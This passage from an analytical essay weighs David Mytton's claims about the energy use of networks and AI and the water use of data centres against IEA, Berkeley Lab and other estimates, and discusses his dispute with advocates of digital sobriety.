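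Streaming still accounts for more than a hundredth of what the usual method suggests, because the viewer also has a share of the baseline. If that share were 15 watts, for instance, the power model would give 15.2 watt-hours for the hour, fairly close to the 19.5 given by the energy-per-gigabyte method. The methods differ much more on how much energy is saved when the viewer turns the film off. The energy-per-gigabyte method predicts a saving of 19.5 watt-hours, while the power model predicts 0.2, because the network goes on using the other 15. As far as the network is concerned, advice to help the environment by lowering the picture quality makes sense only under the energy-per-gigabyte method.

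Two operators' annual figures show the same pattern on a larger scale. From 2016, data traffic at Telefónica and Cogent more than tripled over several years, while network energy use fell by 2.4 per cent at Telefónica and by 50 per cent at Cogent. The energy used per gigabyte is therefore not fixed. But the companies were also replacing old equipment, so their energy use might have fallen further if traffic had stayed flat.

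The main objection to the power model is that the baseline can grow over time. If enough people stream in the evening, operators eventually have to install more capacity, and the new equipment draws power all day. Schien, who co-wrote the Energy Policy reply, also co-wrote *Causal allocation of fixed impacts in product systems* (2025), which makes this point in detail. The paper accepts that a wired network's power draw hardly changes with traffic in the short term. But growth in peak traffic is a main reason for expanding networks, so it assigns more of the baseline to data sent at busy times. On this approach, downloading a game overnight has a smaller footprint than downloading it at nine in the evening.

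Mytton accepts that more traffic raises energy use in the long run because networks have to expand. His answer is that newer, more efficient equipment may offset the increase. I think that is only half an answer,

 because operators would probably have bought more efficient equipment anyway, and the question is how much energy they would have used without the extra traffic. To answer it, a researcher has to model how networks grow. Guennebaud and Bugeau (2024), in *Energy consumption of data transfer*, do this by estimating total consumption under different scenarios of internet use and technology. They also reject energy per gigabyte as a way to judge the effect of a change in usage.

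Mytton admits that the power model is new and that the research so far covers only particular networks, whose results are hard to generalise. Malmodin works for Ericsson, which sells network equipment and benefits if people worry less about data traffic. That is a reason to want measurements from more networks, though Schien and his co-authors agree with Malmodin about the short-term behaviour.

### Measuring and modelling

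Mytton returned to the problem in his 2025 post, where he discussed a study of video decoding, in which a device turns compressed data into a picture. Herglotz and colleagues had compared two ways of finding the energy used. RAPL, a feature of Intel processors, estimates energy from counts of the chip's activity, while a power analyser measures the electricity directly.

Mytton concluded from the comparison that a model such as RAPL is good enough for a programmer who wants to know which of two versions of a program uses less energy, because an error that affects both versions equally won't change the ranking. Finding the actual number of watt-hours requires a meter. He was more doubtful about models of whole services such as video streaming, which involve so many components that small errors build up. Meta's infrastructure, for example, has on the order of 10,000 backend services in a data-centre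 region. He acknowledged that his own network paper also used a simplified example.

The rule is sound, but a meter gives only the total consumption of a shared router or server, so someone still has to decide how much belongs to each user. It also cannot measure future consumption. In *Just measure IT!*, Malmodin (2023) tried to account for the electricity used by one Swedish family's devices and the networks and data centres behind them. He could measure nearly all the electronics in the home with smart plugs and a professional meter, but he had to estimate the family's share of the networks and data centres.

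## What does he say about AI's energy and water use, and does the evidence bear him out?

Mytton's main argument about AI is that the alarming forecasts repeat a mistake he had already found in forecasts for data centres. In *Expect more overestimates of AI energy consumption*, written around the start of 2024, he gave two examples of calculations he distrusted. In one, the forecaster multiplies the energy of a Google search by ten, because an AI answer supposedly costs ten times as much, and then by the number of searches. In the other, the forecaster divides OpenAI's energy use among its 100 million users, then assumes that a billion users would need ten times as much.

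Both calculations work only if the energy per query or per user stays the same, and Mytton expected it to fall quickly. The tenfold figure came from John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, who told Reuters that an AI exchange probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search, but that fine-tuning would soon reduce the expense. Mytton complained that people quoted the figure but left out the expected reduction. The figure was also an estimate of cost, not a measurement of energy.

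Mytton expected AI's energy use to rise at first, then to stop rising in step with demand as efficiency improved, and eventually to level off "even as AI usage grows massively". He gave no date or level for this plateau. In the same post he wrote that nobody can trust a prediction about a complex system more than a few months ahead, which, taken literally, means his own forecast can't be trusted either.

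### Rated power and real power

Mytton also objects to the energy figure used in these calculations. Manufacturers publish a thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most that a chip or server should draw, and people often treat it as the normal draw. In *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, Mytton uses the example of Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that runs most AI. One H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a server with eight of them is rated at 10,200 watts.

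His rule of thumb is that a server draws 75 per cent of its rated power, which gives 7.65 kilowatts here. Over a year of constant work, the server would use about 67,000 kilowatt-hours. Using the full rating would give 89,000, which is a third too high.

The rule comes from measurements by Alex Newkirk and his team, who trained several models on this type of server. The server never reached its rated power, but its draw varied considerably with the settings. Larger batches of data raised the power draw but lowered the total energy used. Spreading the work over more servers finished it sooner but used more energy. So 75 per cent is only a rough average for training, and a server that answers users' questions may behave differently.

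The correction is useful but fairly small, so estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten must have some other problem. A server's rating also leaves out the building's cooling. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.33, a server drawing 7.65 kilowatts needs about 10.2 kilowatts from the grid, which is roughly the server's rating. Someone who used the rating and forgot the cooling would therefore get the right answer by accident.

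### What the totals show

Mytton was more cautious a year after his forecast. In *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, he accepted that total energy use would rise because usage was growing, and he did not repeat the prediction of a plateau. He reported that AI servers in the US used 2 TWh in 2017 and 40 TWh in 2023.

He still thought falling training costs showed where AI was heading. His example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model in 2.788 million GPU-hours for about $5.6 million, excluding other costs. If each GPU accounted for an eighth of a 10.2-kilowatt server running at 75 per cent, the training used about 2.7 million kilowatt-hours (0.0027 TWh). AI servers in the US used roughly 15,000 times as much in 2023. One training run therefore adds little to the total, which depends on how many models companies train and how much people use them.

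The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a bottom-up study that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced at Congress's request, estimates that US data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, when they took 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity. Their use had more than doubled in the five years before Mytton predicted a plateau. He could not have read the study, which came out in December 2024, but the growth was well under way when he made his prediction. AI servers accounted for only part of it, adding 38 TWh between 2017 and 2023, while total use rose by 100 TWh between 2018 and 2023 alone.

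Data centres' electricity use has not levelled off since. In April 2026, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimated that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. Use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent. The agency expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. Shehabi and colleagues expect data centres in the US alone to use between 325 and 580 TWh by 2028. Data centres accounted for around half of the growth in American electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

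These totals are estimates, and the forecasts could be wrong. But the agency's 2030 figure has hardly changed from the 945 TWh it gave in 2025, and growth in 2025 matched its projection. One year is a short test, but it is longer than the few months for which Mytton would trust a forecast.

The evidence supports Mytton on individual queries. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use. The search calculation he criticised would have been badly misleading.

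Electricity use at AI data centres has grown more slowly than demand. The large model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue over the past year, while electricity use rose by half, so energy per user very roughly halved. Electricity use would plateau only if efficiency gains offset all of the growth in demand, and they have fallen far short of that.

The average task also uses more energy than it used to. Generating video, working through a long chain of reasoning or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. A forecaster who multiplied the energy used by today's small text query by the number of future users would also be extrapolating, and the estimate would probably be too low.

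### Which past figure is the "actual" one?

Mytton often compares the alarm about AI to a 2015 forecast that data centres would use 1,200 TWh in 2020. In his 2024 post he gave the "actual" figure as 200 to 220 TWh, but this was an estimate, since nobody had measured the world's data centres. In an earlier post he had written that there were two credible estimates for 2020, 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from Borderstep. He thought the lower one might be too low, because a European survey had put the EU alone at 104 TWh. He was right that the forecast failed, since it was about six times the lower estimate and three times the higher one.

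The choice matters more for his own forecast of a plateau, because the precedent for it is the nearly flat energy use that Masanet's group found for 2010 to 2018. Borderstep, one of the two groups he trusts, estimated that the world's data centres increased their energy use by nearly 40 per cent, from 287 TWh in 2015 to 400 TWh in 2020, though some of this rise may be cryptocurrency mining. Its 2020 paper, which Mytton lists on his resources page, is titled *Efficiency gains are not enough: Data center energy consumption continues to rise significantly*.

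In the 2025 post, Mytton also says his review in Joule "revealed" that only these two groups had credible global models. But the review did not rank the estimates, so his preference for the two groups, though it may be sound, is his own judgement.

Mytton said in an interview for Transformer's *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* that data centres use about 2 per cent of the world's electricity. That is a little high but fair as a round number. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet cite an IEA estimate of 1.5 per cent for 2024, and say AI servers accounted for only about 15 per cent of that, or a little over 0.2 per cent of the world's electricity. Most of the electricity in Mytton's figure therefore went to email, web pages, company databases and other ordinary computing, although AI's use is growing fastest.

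### Is the plateau itself an extrapolation?

The evidence mostly bears Mytton out. When he wrote that efficiency would improve quickly "just as with data centers", he was extrapolating from a past trend, as the forecasters he criticises do, but unlike many of them he explained why the trend might repeat.

One reason was that newer models could do the same work with less computing. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, beat the larger Llama 2 70B on most tests and ran six times faster. Hardware was also improving. Google reported that its 2021 AI chip cut energy use by a factor of 13.7 compared with a 2017 GPU. Companies that offer AI free or for a fixed subscription have a strong incentive to make each answer cheaper. Mytton also expected some of the work to move to phones and laptops, as Apple was planning, although this partly moves the energy use to users' homes.

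These are good reasons to expect the energy needed per task to fall, and it has fallen, but none of them limits the number of tasks. In his post on chip ratings, Mytton quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. In the same sentence, Altman adds that "lower prices lead to much more use". If Altman is right, the efficiency that Mytton relies on could increase demand.

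The 2010s may also be a poor guide to the future. Shehabi and colleagues attribute the flat period in the US to companies moving out of their own server rooms into the cloud or shared facilities, and to better cooling, busier servers and servers that drew less power when idle. Some of these savings can happen only once. Mytton reports that 74 per cent of servers were already in cloud or shared facilities by 2023. Google's best sites had a PUE of 1.08, so even perfect cooling and power supply would save them only about 7 per cent of their energy. Future savings will have to come mainly from chips, models and software.

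Koomey and Masanet are more sympathetic to the idea that the pattern could repeat. Data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, which led the industry to take efficiency seriously. Growth then slowed and almost stopped. They think AI companies have started to take efficiency seriously too, after initially buying whatever hardware was available, and they see vast room for improvement. They also reject the argument that greater efficiency inevitably raises total energy use. In their view, demand is rising because a new technology is spreading, and it would be rising even without efficiency gains.

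Even so, they say it is not yet clear how much efficiency gains will offset the growth, and they recommend working with several scenarios. Masanet leads one of the two groups Mytton trusts, but this position is much more cautious than Mytton's.

Energy use could also level off for reasons other than efficiency. The IEA points to shortages of memory chips and grid connections, and to the industry's growing dependence on outside investors. If construction stopped because funding ran out, the result would look like the plateau Mytton predicted, but he said that plateau would come while usage was still growing massively.

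He does not seem to have revisited the forecast in 2026. The latest article in his list of energy posts is the 2025 one on video, and his public comments this year have been mostly about security.

### Water

Mytton told Transformer that data centres account for 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the world's water use, which looks too high. Das (2026), in *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030*, cites an estimate by the research firm Rystad Energy that data centres worldwide consumed 222 billion litres in 2025. The figures in Mytton's own water paper imply that the US alone withdraws about 445 trillion litres a year. The world's data centres would therefore use the equivalent of 0.05 per cent of US withdrawals, and a much smaller share of the world's.

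Rystad's estimate seems to leave out the water that power stations use, but even with that water included, the percentage fits the US better than the world. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts American data centres' direct consumption at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, and the water consumed in generating their electricity at 211 billion gallons in 2023. Together that is about 2.4 billion litres a day, or 0.2 per cent of national withdrawals. Mytton's paper had given 0.14 per cent for the US, so he may have applied an American figure to the whole world. If so, the mistake made data centres look worse, so it doesn't suggest a bias towards the industry.

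His more important point, which he also makes in his water paper, is that water is a local problem. Carbon emissions, by contrast, do the same damage wherever they occur, so he dislikes it when people group water with energy as one environmental concern.

Newer evidence supports him on this and makes the local problem look worse. According to the Water Foundation, two-thirds of new data centre construction in the US since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress. It expects direct water consumption to reach 60 to 110 billion gallons a year by 2030, at least three times the present level. Transformer suggests that companies could solve the water problem almost entirely by choosing better sites, but so far they have mostly chosen dry ones for their land prices, tax breaks and cheap power.

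The time of year matters too. In *Data centres cooling drives heatwave demand*, Alexander (2026) describes meter readings that England's Environment Agency collected from around 200 data centres. Their water use peaked clearly in summer, when supplies in London and the South East are under most pressure. A town has to build its pipes and reservoirs for that peak, so even a local annual average can hide the strain on supply.

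### Individual choices and "digital sobriety"

Mytton thinks the companies that build and run computing are responsible for cutting its footprint. On his page about sustainable computing, he writes that an individual's environmental impact "rounds to zero", because some people will change their behaviour but most won't. He wants the electricity supply and the equipment to become cleaner, so that everyone benefits without having to do anything.

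The arithmetic also supports him on ordinary chat. Transformer puts a query at 0.2 to 0.3 watt-hours, so even 1,000 queries a day would use no more than 0.3 kilowatt-hours, about 1 per cent of an average American household's electricity. Heavier uses can take a much larger share. If a task needs a thousand times as much energy as a text query, which is within the IEA's range, someone who runs 30 a day uses up to 9 kilowatt-hours, nearly a third of the household's total. A programmer with several agents running all day might use that much.

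Mytton is much more hostile to "digital sobriety", a movement strongest in the French-speaking world. Péréa, Gérard and de Benedittis (2023), in *Digital sobriety*, describe it as using less technology to make society more sustainable, and trace it to the idea of degrowth. Mytton, in *Value judgments and sustainable computing*, calls such views "puritan" and says people should reject any analysis based on them. He argues that data is unlike physical goods, because storing more photos or watching a film in 4K does not stop anyone else from doing the same. He says that deleting photos makes people feel useful but achieves almost nothing, and that proposals such as an internet speed limit let some people judge how others use their computers.

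This is convincing for photos and films, especially given what his network paper found about streaming, but less so for AI. A GPU generating one person's video cannot do someone else's work at the same time, and chips and grid connections are scarce. Mytton's own paper on west London described data centres and new housing competing for the same grid capacity.

Some researchers who want to limit demand make a different argument from the one Mytton attacks. Adrian Friday, a computer scientist at Lancaster, argued for "climate proportional computing" in *Infinite growth without environmental impact?* (Friday, 2023). In a 2026 keynote, which he summarises on his Lancaster University page, he argued for limiting the overall growth of computing, and against adopting expensive techniques at scale unless society can sustain them and they are worth the impact. He worries about rebound effects, where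 a more efficient service becomes cheaper and people use more of it, and about electronic waste, which clean electricity does not reduce.

Friday is mainly addressing the people who decide, for example, whether to build AI into every web search, so the negligible effect of one user's choices doesn't weaken his argument. He and Mytton agree that the system has to change, but disagree about whether it also has to grow more slowly.

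Mytton is right that digital sobriety involves value judgements, and some of its supporters say so openly. Szilas (2024), in *Digital Sobriety*, argues that it requires a way of life that turns away from what is new, fast, individualistic and focused on progress. Many people would not want to live like that. But Mytton's goal, "to be able to use more and more IT services" with less environmental impact, also assumes that more computing is good. He has a commercial interest in computing's growth, as the head of a company that sells protection for AI applications.

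His objection would be stronger if efficiency had already stopped the growth in energy use. Use is still rising by 17 per cent a year, so his approach depends on clean power growing at least as fast. Supporters of limits need to explain who would decide which uses of computing are worthwhile. The charges for reserving grid capacity that Mytton and his co-authors proposed for west London would partly avoid that question, because each company would decide whether its own computing was worth the price.
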